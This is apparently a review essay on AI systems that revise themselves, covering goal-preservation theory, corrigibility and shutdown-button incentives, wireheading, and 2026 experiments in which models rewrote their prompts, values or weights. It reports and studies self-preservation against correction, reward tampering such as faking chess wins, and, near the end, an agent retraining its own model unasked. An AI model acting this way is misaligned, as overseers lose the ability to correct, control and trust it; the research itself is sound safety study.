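Two systems can make the same decisions and still work differently inside. Consciousness researchers have argued about whether such differences matter. In 2019, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues published the unfolding argument, which concerns recurrent networks, the kind that feed their activity back into themselves. If a recurrent network runs for ten steps, an engineer can stack ten copies of it so that each passes its result to the next. The stack has no loops, but it gives the same output as the original network for every input.

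Integrated information theory, a prominent theory of consciousness, implies that a network with loops could be conscious while a stack of layers without loops could not, even if both gave the same answers to every question, including questions about what they experience. Doerig and colleagues conclude that no experiment based on behaviour or reports could support the theory, and that it is therefore either false or unscientific. Defenders of the theory deny that behaviour and reports are the only evidence that counts.

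We can unfold the refund program in the same way by writing ten multiplications in a row, one for each possible good review. The unfolded program gives the same result as the original for up to ten good reviews but cannot process an eleventh. It would need another stage for each additional review, just as a recurrent network that runs for longer needs a taller stack.

The two programs respond differently when someone intervenes. Suppose the shop's manager decides after ten good reviews that the limit has become too generous, and restores the program and its settings to the version from launch day. The self-revising program goes back to 50 dollars, and the next good review raises the limit to 55. The program with the fixed formula has never changed, so restoring it has no effect. It still grants refunds of up to 129.69 dollars, and the next good review raises the limit to 142.66. To lower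 the limit, the manager would have to change the formula or the record of reviews.

The unfolding argument has less force for AI systems. Nobody has an independent way to check whether a network has experiences, but engineers can open the refund program and see where it stores the limit. A system's organisation matters to them because it determines what they can change and what effect each change will have.

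A system's organisation can also change when its behaviour hardly does. Everitt and colleagues note that some self-modifications might speed up a system's computation while leaving its behaviour essentially identical. The policy would be almost unchanged, but an engineer who had spent a month checking the old code might have to start again.

These differences are real, but they don't clearly make self-revising systems a separate kind. Some store what they have learned in one readable number, while others spread it across files, skills and weights. Tallam considers the difference between new weights and an edited SOUL.md qualitative. New weights can affect the response to every input, but a single line in SOUL.md telling the agent to distrust its user could also affect almost everything it does. The two seem to differ mainly in how far a change spreads and how easily people can find it, and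 both vary by degree.

### What testers know at the start

Someone who tests the refund system on launch day might try every whole-dollar request up to $1,000 and find that it refuses anything above $50. That result accurately describes the starting state, but it is out of date after the first good review. In the mathematical argument, the starting state and the history are both inputs to one function, and the tester has tried that function only with an empty history.

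For such a simple system, the rest is easy to work out. After 20 reviews, each good or bad, there are $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) possible histories. The tester can see from one line of code that only the number of good reviews affects the limit, which leaves just 21 cases to consider. No comparable shortcut exists for an OpenClaw agent, because its next state depends on what a language model writes after reading text that nobody has written yet. The fixed function exists, but nobody can write it in a form that helps predict what the agent will do.

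Tallam describes the position of the people in charge with a further equation:

$$y_t = O(x_t)$$

Developers never observe the system's full state $x_t$, only the part $y_t$ that shows up in readable files, logs and behaviour. On this account, the values they train into a model before release become an initial condition, which still influences what the system does later but no longer fully determines it.

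Testers don't fully understand single-pass models either. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow compares neural networks to Turing machines because, for the most part, we can study both only through their inputs and outputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{4699}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and no test could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

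Testers of a single-pass model test the same function that its users will later rely on. If it fails on 2 out of 1,000 typical prompts, it should fail about as often in use, provided that people send it similar prompts. A self-revising system's failure rate should carry over only if the system's state is also similar, and that depends partly on what the system has done since the test. Testers can simulate months of work, but this costs more, and the simulated customers may not behave like real ones. This is a difference of degree, though probably a large one.

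One possible difference in kind comes from Rice's theorem, which Fortnow mentions. By this theorem, no general method can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has some property of interest, such as ever giving a certain answer. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that always stops after a fixed number of tokens and has a limited input length, because someone could in principle try every prompt. It does apply to systems that can keep writing and rereading their own notes without limit, since they can simulate any Turing machine. But real computers have limited memory, so the contrast holds only for idealised systems. The theorem also doesn't rule out understanding a particular program completely, as people can with the refund system.

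### Whether "it adapts" depends on the frame

People who know all the facts about the refund system might still disagree about whether it adapts. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such questions have no answer until someone chooses a reference frame. They build on the conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, and treat a frame as four decisions: where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to consider, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

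On adaptation, Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that "every system is adaptive with respect to" something. They also cite their own earlier theorem that every policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour an observer considers meaningful. For example, a policy that assigns one action to each situation adapts whenever the situation changes if any change in output counts as adaptation, but it never adapts if only a new response to the same situation counts.

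On this view, both descriptions of the refund system are correct, depending on what counts as its input. If the input is only the current request, the system adapts, because it refuses a request for 120 dollars in one month and grants the same request in another. If the input also includes all the reviews, the system doesn't adapt, because it always gives the same answer to the same input.

Whether a system revises itself can also depend on where we draw its boundary. Abel and colleagues repeat an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which someone holding a stick can treat it as part of themselves or as part of their surroundings, depending on what they are doing. They also cite a result by Jiang (2019) that the best policy for an agent can depend on where we draw its boundary. An OpenClaw agent revises itself if the boundary includes its files, but not if it includes only the language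 model. A system that trains its own weights is harder to describe as unchanging, because a boundary that excluded the weights would leave very little inside it.

Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. Their general point is convincing, but their further claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary seems too strong. They admit that they don't yet know how to choose between frames, but one option they suggest is to prefer frames that help us predict or explain what a system does. Floridi and Sanders defended their levels of abstraction in a similar way.

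A question can also have a definite answer within a frame. A passenger on a train is moving relative to the ground and still relative to the carriage, and both are facts. Similarly, suppose we treat everything a system stores as part of the system and ask whether its earlier outputs can change its response to a given later request. The answer is yes for the refund system and no for a single-pass model, with no intermediate cases, so in this frame self-revising systems differ in kind from single-pass models.

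However, very simple devices fall on the same side of this line as a hyperagent. A delicatessen's ticket machine prints 41 when one customer presses the button and 42 when the next customer does, because printing a ticket raises the number it stores. Its own output has changed how it responds to the same input. If this is a difference in kind, it is too slight to support the idea that self-revision turns a mechanism into something else. A hyperagent differs from the ticket machine in how much of itself it can change and in how hard it is to predict its later behavior from its starting state, and these are differences of degree.

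## What a rational agent would do with the power to change itself

Although self-revising systems can be hard to predict, several theorists expect that any capable system that pursues goals and can rewrite itself will try to keep its current goals. If they are right, self-revision matters for control partly because an agent could use it to protect a goal that its designers want to correct.

Most of their arguments concern ideal agents, which always choose the action with the highest expected utility. A utility function scores outcomes or histories by how good they are for the agent. An OpenClaw agent has no utility function in its files, so these arguments apply to it only to the extent that it behaves as if it had one.

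### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain tendencies, including one towards self-improvement, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained that a system that finds a better algorithm will perform better for the rest of its existence, which makes this kind of change unusually valuable. But a change that subtly altered the system's goals would last just as long, and the results could be terrible by the standard of its present goals.

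Suppose an agent loves books, and an arsonist suggests that it change itself to enjoy burning them. If it accepts, it will spend its future destroying what it now wants to protect. This is about the worst change it could make, judged by its current goal, so it will refuse and will guard whatever part of itself stores that goal. Omohundro also expects such systems to state their goals more explicitly over time, because later versions will make changes of their own, and the present version can only ensure that those changes serve its goals if the goals are clear.

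Omohundro's argument differs from Bratman's case for stable plans, which relied on the limits of an agent's time and knowledge. An agent with unlimited time could replace its plans at every step, but by Omohundro's argument it would still have a reason to keep its goals. The argument also doesn't require the agent to value stability or its own survival. A chess robot would resist being switched off because it couldn't play chess while off.

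Omohundro allows three exceptions to the rule that a rational agent would preserve its goals. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different function. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use. In the most realistic case, an agent facing conflict might give itself a taste for costly revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking. In all three cases, the agent changes its goals because doing so serves the goals it already has. Omohundro's claim is therefore that an agent judges possible changes by its current goals, which usually leads it to keep them.

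Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement by denying a system access to its own code. He argues that a truly intelligent system would look for a way around the barrier, perhaps by building a separate program to do what it could not do itself. This assumes that the system can find a way around the barrier and has enough to gain from doing so, which may not be true of every system with a goal.

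### Rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine turns a similar idea into a rule. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One part works on the task and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for possible rewrites of the program together with proofs that they would help. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment. The program carries out a rewrite only if the searcher has proved that

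$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

where each side is the expected utility of everything that follows. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side covers every better rewrite the searcher might find if it kept going, so the machine never accepts a change when it would do better to wait. Schmidhuber calls such changes globally optimal, though only relative to the original search strategy and assuming the axioms are consistent. Waiting can also be the worse choice. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at eight in the evening, and the shops close at half past. It could prove that setting out now is better than continuing to work out the ideal route to the supermarket.

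The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. It may also delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, if repeating one action forever is the most rewarding thing it can do. This would serve its goal but end its ability to revise itself. An agent could therefore have a good reason to stop being one under Floridi and Sanders's adaptability criterion.

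Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reached a similar conclusion about an agent that doesn't need to search for proofs because it can calculate the value of every option. After each history $h$, this agent chooses an action $a'$ and also a policy $\pi'$ to follow from then on. The value of a policy $\pi$ that makes these choices is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma \, v(\pi', ha')$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The same utility function $u$ judges every step, even those that come after a change of policy.

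Hibbard proves that this agent will never change its policy. A new policy could be better only if it did better after at least one observation, but the current policy already picks the best combination of action and successor in every situation. The same reasoning rules out a change of utility function.

The proof depends on a convention that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Hibbard considers this reasonable because any other change would not be worth the effort. Without this convention, an agent could swap its policy for any other that seemed equally good. If it failed to see what a change would do to it, it could then make a harmful one, because that change would look as good as no change.

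### Three ways to value a change to oneself

Everitt and colleagues drop Hibbard's convention and show that the result depends on how an agent evaluates its future. In the model from the previous section, each action also selects the agent's next policy:

$$a_t = (\breve{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$$

Here $\breve{a}_t$ is what the agent does in the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is its next policy. In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function $u_{t+1}$ instead and then follows the best policy for that function. An agent that always chooses its current policy or utility function never modifies itself.

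The agent receives utility between 0 and 1 at each step. If it received the maximum every time, the total would be $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so no future can be worth more than this.

An agent that compares possible changes to itself needs to settle which utility function will judge the future and which policy it expects to follow. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by their answers:

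| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its current one, although this makes little difference |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one |
| Realistic | Its current one | The one it will have by then |

If $Q$ is the value of an action, $V$ is the value of what comes after it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what might happen, then in simplified notation

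$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi}]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}]$$

In each line, $V$ is the value of the future as judged by that line's kind of agent. Designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build one of the two faulty kinds. For example, a designer who assumes that an agent's actions affect only the outside world will typically build an ignorant agent.

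### A chess player that can rewrite its goal

Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility at each step is the reward it receives for playing legal moves and winning. A bug in the interface also lets the agent type a command that changes its utility function to a constant 1, so that every outcome would satisfy it perfectly.

To see what each kind of agent would do, suppose the discount factor is 0.9, good play earns 0.6 per step, and careless play earns 0.1. Good play forever is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$, and careless play forever $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$. An agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to prefer one move to another, so assume it plays carelessly from the next step on.

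| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of changing it to 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ | Change it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | $0.6 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.5$ | Keep it |

The hedonistic agent expects to be completely satisfied from now on, and it doesn't care that its present self would disapprove of the chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that changing its utility function to always equal 1 is the best possible policy for such an agent in any situation, because no future can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ and this change guarantees that value.

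The ignorant agent expects to keep playing good chess however it changes itself. It ignores the effects of the change when it predicts the future, so it values two actions equally if they differ only in how they modify the agent. It may therefore damage itself by accident, much as a rover on Mars might run into a rock and break its computer.

The realistic agent expects that changing its utility function would lead to one more good move followed by careless play. It judges that outcome by its current goal, so it leaves its utility function alone. If either of the other agents makes the change, the outcome is also worth 1.5 by its designers' original standard.

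Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent's changes to itself are always safe, in the sense that every later policy is as good as the first by the original utility function. They assume that the agent starts with an optimal policy, and show that each later policy must then be optimal too. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so switching to a policy that did worse after even one of them would have a lower expected value than making no change, and an optimal policy wouldn't choose it.

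This result is stronger than Hibbard's. Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true for ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent avoids harmful changes, however the agent chooses between options of equal value. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that plays the same moves.

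Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function, since that is what it maximises. The theorem also leaves a large gap, because a realistic chess player that wouldn't change its utility function might still alter the chess program to report a win after every game. Its utility is the reward, so its goal would be unchanged, but it would not play the chess its designers wanted. Omohundro made a similar point about a robot whose goal is to increase an internal counter of games won. It could raise the counter without playing, so Omohundro recommends defining goals by what should happen in the world.

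### When the designers want to change the goal

A realistic agent resists harmful changes to its goal, but by the same calculation it also resists correction. Suppose the designers of the chess player realise that they wanted a patient teacher rather than a strong opponent, and try to replace its utility function. If the original function scores patient teaching as low as careless play, the replacement is worth 1.5 to the agent and staying as it is is worth 6, so it would accept any loss of utility below 4.5 to stop them. Understanding that they had made a mistake wouldn't change the calculation, because its utility function doesn't refer to what they meant.

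Everitt and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with a related one that arises when designers want an agent's utility function to change as it learns more about what people value. A realistic agent would prefer to stop itself from learning, because any new utility function would lead it away from its present one. Hedonistic agents also pose a risk. In the worst case, one that had made itself permanently satisfied would care only about surviving to stay that way, and might be very hard to stop.

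*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. The agent must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive them, and should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. When it modifies itself or builds other systems, it must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" aim than specifying all human values, because it requires that people can still intervene if the system goes wrong.

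Soares and colleagues use a small test case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers may press the button, and then the agent acts again. An obvious approach is to give the agent a normal utility function if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does.

The size of this reward matters a great deal. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 6, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent could interfere to lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but doing either would reduce the value of its normal work to 5.

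| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing unlikely | Make pressing likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | **4.7** | 2.3 |
| 6 | **6.0** | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 5.5 | **9.5** |

If the reward for shutting down is low, the agent tries to stop people from pressing the button; if it is high, the agent tries to get them to press it, and might even do something harmful on purpose to make them. It leaves the button alone when shutting down is worth about as much as carrying on, but this balance is fragile. Winning the lottery, for example, could make the agent's normal work more valuable and give it a reason to prevent shutdown again.

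A technique called utility indifference keeps the balance by adjusting the reward. If $U_N$ is the normal utility function and $U_S$ is the one for shutting down, the agent receives $U_S + f(a_1)$ when someone presses the button, where $a_1$ is its first action and

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1]$$

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. It shuts down if someone does, and it won't give up any normal utility to make pressing more or less likely.

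This agent also chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take slightly more work. It will leave that feature out, however dangerous the machines are, because $f$ compensates it for anything it loses in the shutdown case. For the same reason, it won't accept even a small inconvenience to keep its own shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its code, whereas a system that cannot modify itself would at least keep the shutdown code its programmers wrote.

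The agent may also use the button to avoid bad luck. Soares and colleagues imagine that it gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent considers only the unpressed case, so it values building the arm at 10.

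Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their requirements. They also advise against just adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still have a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalties didn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They suggest that making an agent corrigible may require abandoning utility maximisation altogether. A system that doesn't maximise a fixed utility function might be easier to correct, but the proof that an agent's changes to itself are safe wouldn't apply to it.

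### Agents that make small mistakes

The safety theorem for realistic agents assumes that they always choose the best action and know what each change to themselves would do. No real system meets these conditions. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that an agent that nearly meets them isn't always nearly as safe as one that meets them fully.

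They consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best available by up to $\varepsilon$, measured in expected discounted utility. If it can modify itself, the expected future utility that it has lost by step $t$ can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

This grows exponentially until there is nothing left to lose. With a discount factor of 0.9, as in the chess example, and an error of 0.01, the limits are:

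| Step | Largest expected loss of future utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10, the maximum |

The loss can grow this much because the agent discounts the future. At step 1, a loss of 10 units at step 67 counts as only $10 \times 0.9^{66}$, or slightly less than 0.01. An agent that makes errors of up to 0.01 might therefore choose a successor that will be useless from step 67 onwards. This mistake is tiny by the agent's initial standard, but large for the people who rely on the system at step 67. With heavier discounting ($\gamma = 0.5$), the agent could lose everything by step 9. An agent that made the same errors but couldn't modify itself would never be more than 0.01 below the best available.

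Errors in what an agent knows are less dangerous. Suppose an agent always chooses the best action according to its own utility function, but that function differs from the correct one by up to 0.01 per step. The agent can lose at most $2 \times 0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.2$, whether or not it can modify itself, and this limit doesn't grow over time. The agent chooses well by a nearly correct standard, so it has no reason to adopt a worse one. Tětek and colleagues find the same pattern for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about the world or a slightly wrong discount factor.

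These are limits on the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change it likes and that nobody corrects it. But the result weakens the prediction that capable agents will keep their goals. An imperfect agent may protect its goals against obvious threats and still lose them through changes that each looked almost harmless. It would then need correction, and Tětek and colleagues see their result as another reason to study corrigibility.

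### Trusting a successor's proofs

A realistic agent knows how each possible successor would behave. This is hard in practice if the successor is better at reasoning than the original, because the original may not be able to work out what the successor will do. The original then needs some general reason to trust the successor.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem using agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an agent and its successor each take an action only if they can prove, in some formal system $T$, that it is safe. To avoid checking every action the successor might take, the first agent tries to prove in advance that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe.

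Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, prevents this. Let $\Box P$ mean that $T$ proves the statement $P$. Then

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

To trust its successor about a particular action, the agent has to prove that if $T$ proves the action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only if it can already prove that the action is safe, so it gains nothing from trusting the successor. This difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, also prevents the agent from trusting $T$ in general. If $T$ proved $\Box P \rightarrow P$ for every statement $P$, including $1 = 2$, it would also prove $1 = 2$.

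The agent could build a successor that uses a weaker formal system, since a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But if every generation did this, each could prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what a self-improving system needs. A Gödel machine would presumably face the same problem if it relied on a new proof searcher's future results. Schmidhuber expects that it will usually make smaller changes, such as speeding up parts of the existing searcher.

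The obstacle seems less serious for agents that don't require proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but the paper sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Similarly, someone who employs an expert trusts the expert's conclusions without being able to check them all. Current AI systems don't prove anything before they edit their instructions, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them, but they also lack the guarantee that a proof would have given.

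### Changes that make learning impossible

An agent can keep its goals and still make itself worse at pursuing them. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when agents that can change how they learn would still be able to learn reliably from examples.

The answer depends on how many different patterns the agent's possible rules can fit. Suppose a bank's system flags any payment above a certain amount as fraud. For a single past payment, some limit gives the right result whether or not the payment was fraudulent. For two payments, no limit can flag the smaller one and clear the larger. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way, so here it is 1. If the system could use a different limit for each customer and each hour of the day, the VC dimension would be much higher. With enough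 such freedom, the system could fit its past records perfectly, mistakes included, and be no better at recognising the next fraud.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if there is a finite limit on the VC dimension, a measure of capacity, of all the sets of rules it could come to use. An agent can easily exceed every limit if its utility function rewards fitting its data and adds even a slight bonus for greater capacity, because each expansion provably raises its utility and it accepts one after another. Even without the bonus, an agent that can keep adding capacity may also exceed every limit unless something stops it.

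The agents in this model also require proof before they change themselves, but only proof of an immediate gain. A Gödel machine compares entire futures, so it could reject a change that would spoil its later learning, provided that its utility function counted later performance and its axioms were strong enough to show the harm.

To prevent the problem, Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a change only if the new rules stay below a fixed limit on capacity and reduce the error on a separate set of examples by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$. Here $\varepsilon_V$ is the margin of error in that measurement and $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth having. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points, the required improvement is 1 point, and the old rules have a measured error of 20%. The new rules must then have a measured error of 15% or less. Even if both measurements are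 off by the full margin, the true error still falls from at least 18% to at most 17%. In numerical experiments, agents with this rule accepted a few early changes and then stopped, while agents without it kept changing and got worse on new data.

The theorem concerns a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. An agent that loses this guarantee may still learn well from the data it gets, as large neural networks often do even though they can memorise random labels. The proposed rule is useful for control because people can choose both tests before the agent starts to change itself, but only if they also stop the agent from rewriting the tests.

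## What language models do when they can change themselves

Nobody can extract a utility function from a language model, so we can't use the theorems about self-modification to predict how it would choose to change itself. In four studies from the autumn of 2026, researchers instead gave models the means to change themselves and observed what they did. The models edited their written instructions in two of the studies and changed weights in the other two.

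The results also bear on whether a model's changes to itself express standards of its own or habits left by its training, a question the theorems don't address.

### When models decide to stop

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models control of their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation begins. Each model started with an empty prompt. In every round it could draft a new version, hold test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and adopt or reject it. A run ended when the model declared that no further change would help, or after 20 rounds.

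There were three different instructions. One set no goal and left the model to use the tools as it liked. Another asked it to make itself happier, and the third asked it to make itself better, and in both cases the model had to decide what the word meant. All three told the model that it was free to stop. Each model had three runs under each instruction, 54 in total. The table shows how many of them ended because the model declared itself finished:

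| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Drafts rejected, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4% |

Both Claude models always stopped, usually within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the limit to see whether the model would eventually stop, and it was still making changes after 101 rounds.

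Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model and much less on the instruction. This is clearly true of the Claude models and GPT-4o. But GPT-5.1 always stopped when it had no goal and never stopped when it was trying to be happier. Grok-4 stopped in every run except the three in which it was trying to be better, which a technical limit ended after 18 or 19 rounds. For these two models, the instruction seems to have mattered a great deal. There were also only three runs per combination of model and instruction, so a single different outcome would change a rate by 33 percentage points.

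The models that kept changing themselves did so in different ways. In its fiftieth round, GPT-4o kept the eight sections of its prompt and mostly swapped adjectives, changing "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic". It described the result as a remarkable evolution. Grok-4 once added the words "health literacy" to a list and called this a genuine step forward. When the goal was to become happier, Gemini invented a new character for itself in each round and criticized the last one. For example, it replaced the Weaver with the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow.

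In one run, Claude Sonnet did the opposite and cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

### Whether the changes made a difference

A model might keep revising itself because it keeps finding real improvements. To test this, Stroganov sampled changes from the runs in which models tried to be better. For each change, the model answered one of its own earlier test questions twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced which answer. It judged each pair in both orders, and Stroganov counted the verdict only if it was the same both times.

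| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o's hundred rounds of work apparently made no difference that GPT-4o could detect. GPT-5.1 did worse because its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more concrete answers from the older prompts.

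The two Claude models' results are less impressive than they look, because most of their wins came from the first round, which compared a new prompt with an empty one. Only six comparisons tested their later changes. Two favored the change, two favored the earlier version, and two gave no consistent verdict. If anything, this suggests the models were right to stop early.

Using each model as its own judge can hide real differences between answers. A judge that always preferred whichever answer came first would never give a consistent verdict, even if one answer was much better. GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the answers all 20 times, so its result may partly reflect poor judgement rather than identical answers.

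The models also rely heavily on very little evidence. A language model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time, so one conversation is weak evidence of which prompt is better. Stroganov searched 631 notes in which models explained or evaluated their changes, and found none in which a model considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance.

### What happened to the values

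Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first round. Stroganov searched all 134 prompts from the runs without a goal for words related to domination, deception and seeking power, and found none. Mentions of harm were always about avoiding it.

The values were less stable from one round to the next. Stroganov tracked vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and in 22 of the 54 runs the words for at least one of these disappeared from the prompt at some point. A model can stop mentioning a value without giving it up, as Claude Sonnet probably did when it cut its prompt to eight words, or keep mentioning a value that it ignores. The study measured the wording of the prompts, and its only test of behaviour was the comparison of answers, which didn't check whether the models became more or less honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5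 also sorted many of the statements into values, and Claude helped to write the paper, which Stroganov discloses as a possible source of bias.

Self-descriptions could change much more than values. In one run, GPT-4o first wrote that, as an AI, it doesn't feel emotions as people do. By the tenth round its prompt no longer mentioned AI, and the last version begins "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy".

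Liang and colleagues studied values given to an agent from outside. In their coding loop, the agent starts each session by reading an instruction file, which can include a short statement of values. They wrote four such statements, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. In the *openness* statement, they instructed the agent to prefer bold changes to safe adjustments, and in the *conservation* statement, to reuse approaches that had already worked. The other two cover *self-enhancement* and *self-transcendence*. One control group received a sentence stating that the agent had no values, and another received irrelevant text of about the same length.

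In the main experiments, the software restored the original statement before every session, so the agent couldn't change it. Each group had ten runs of 15 sessions on each of six programming tasks. Across all the tasks, agents with the openness values scored higher than those without values, and agents with the conservation values scored lower.

The researchers then let agents edit their values on one of these tasks, a contest problem about drawing a polygon. Edits carried over to later sessions, but the safety rules stayed fixed. The average final scores were:

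| Starting values | Fixed | Editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 60,383 points to 20,391, about a third of its original size. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. Luck partly determines which groups score highest and lowest in any experiment, so the gap would probably have narrowed on a second attempt anyway. But openness and conservation differed so clearly when the values were fixed that luck is unlikely to explain all of the narrowing.

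On a preliminary reading, most of the edited statements became very specific to the task and several times their original length. They may have become more like working notes than values. Nobody tested whether they would help with a different task.

The agents evidently didn't protect the values they had been given. This doesn't contradict the argument that a rational agent would preserve its goals, because the agents may have treated the score as the goal and the values as advice on how to reach it. But in that case the openness group made a mistake by rewriting advice that was helping it. An agent could see its scores improving from session to session but couldn't see how it would have done with the original statement, so, like the models that rewrote their prompts, it couldn't tell whether its changes were helping.

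### Retraining a model to fix an application

The models in these two studies had information showing that they could edit their own instructions. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an agent that changed itself while working on another task. Irregular is a security company, so it has a commercial interest in finding such risks.

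The experiment used an open-weights model, meaning one whose weights the people running it can change. One copy powered an application that translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented. Another powered a coding agent that maintained the application. Both copies loaded the same stored weights. At the start, the application got none of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training or replacing the model.

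The agent concluded that the model was causing the problem. It trained the model further and installed the new version. That version then ran the application and would also run every future copy of the agent.

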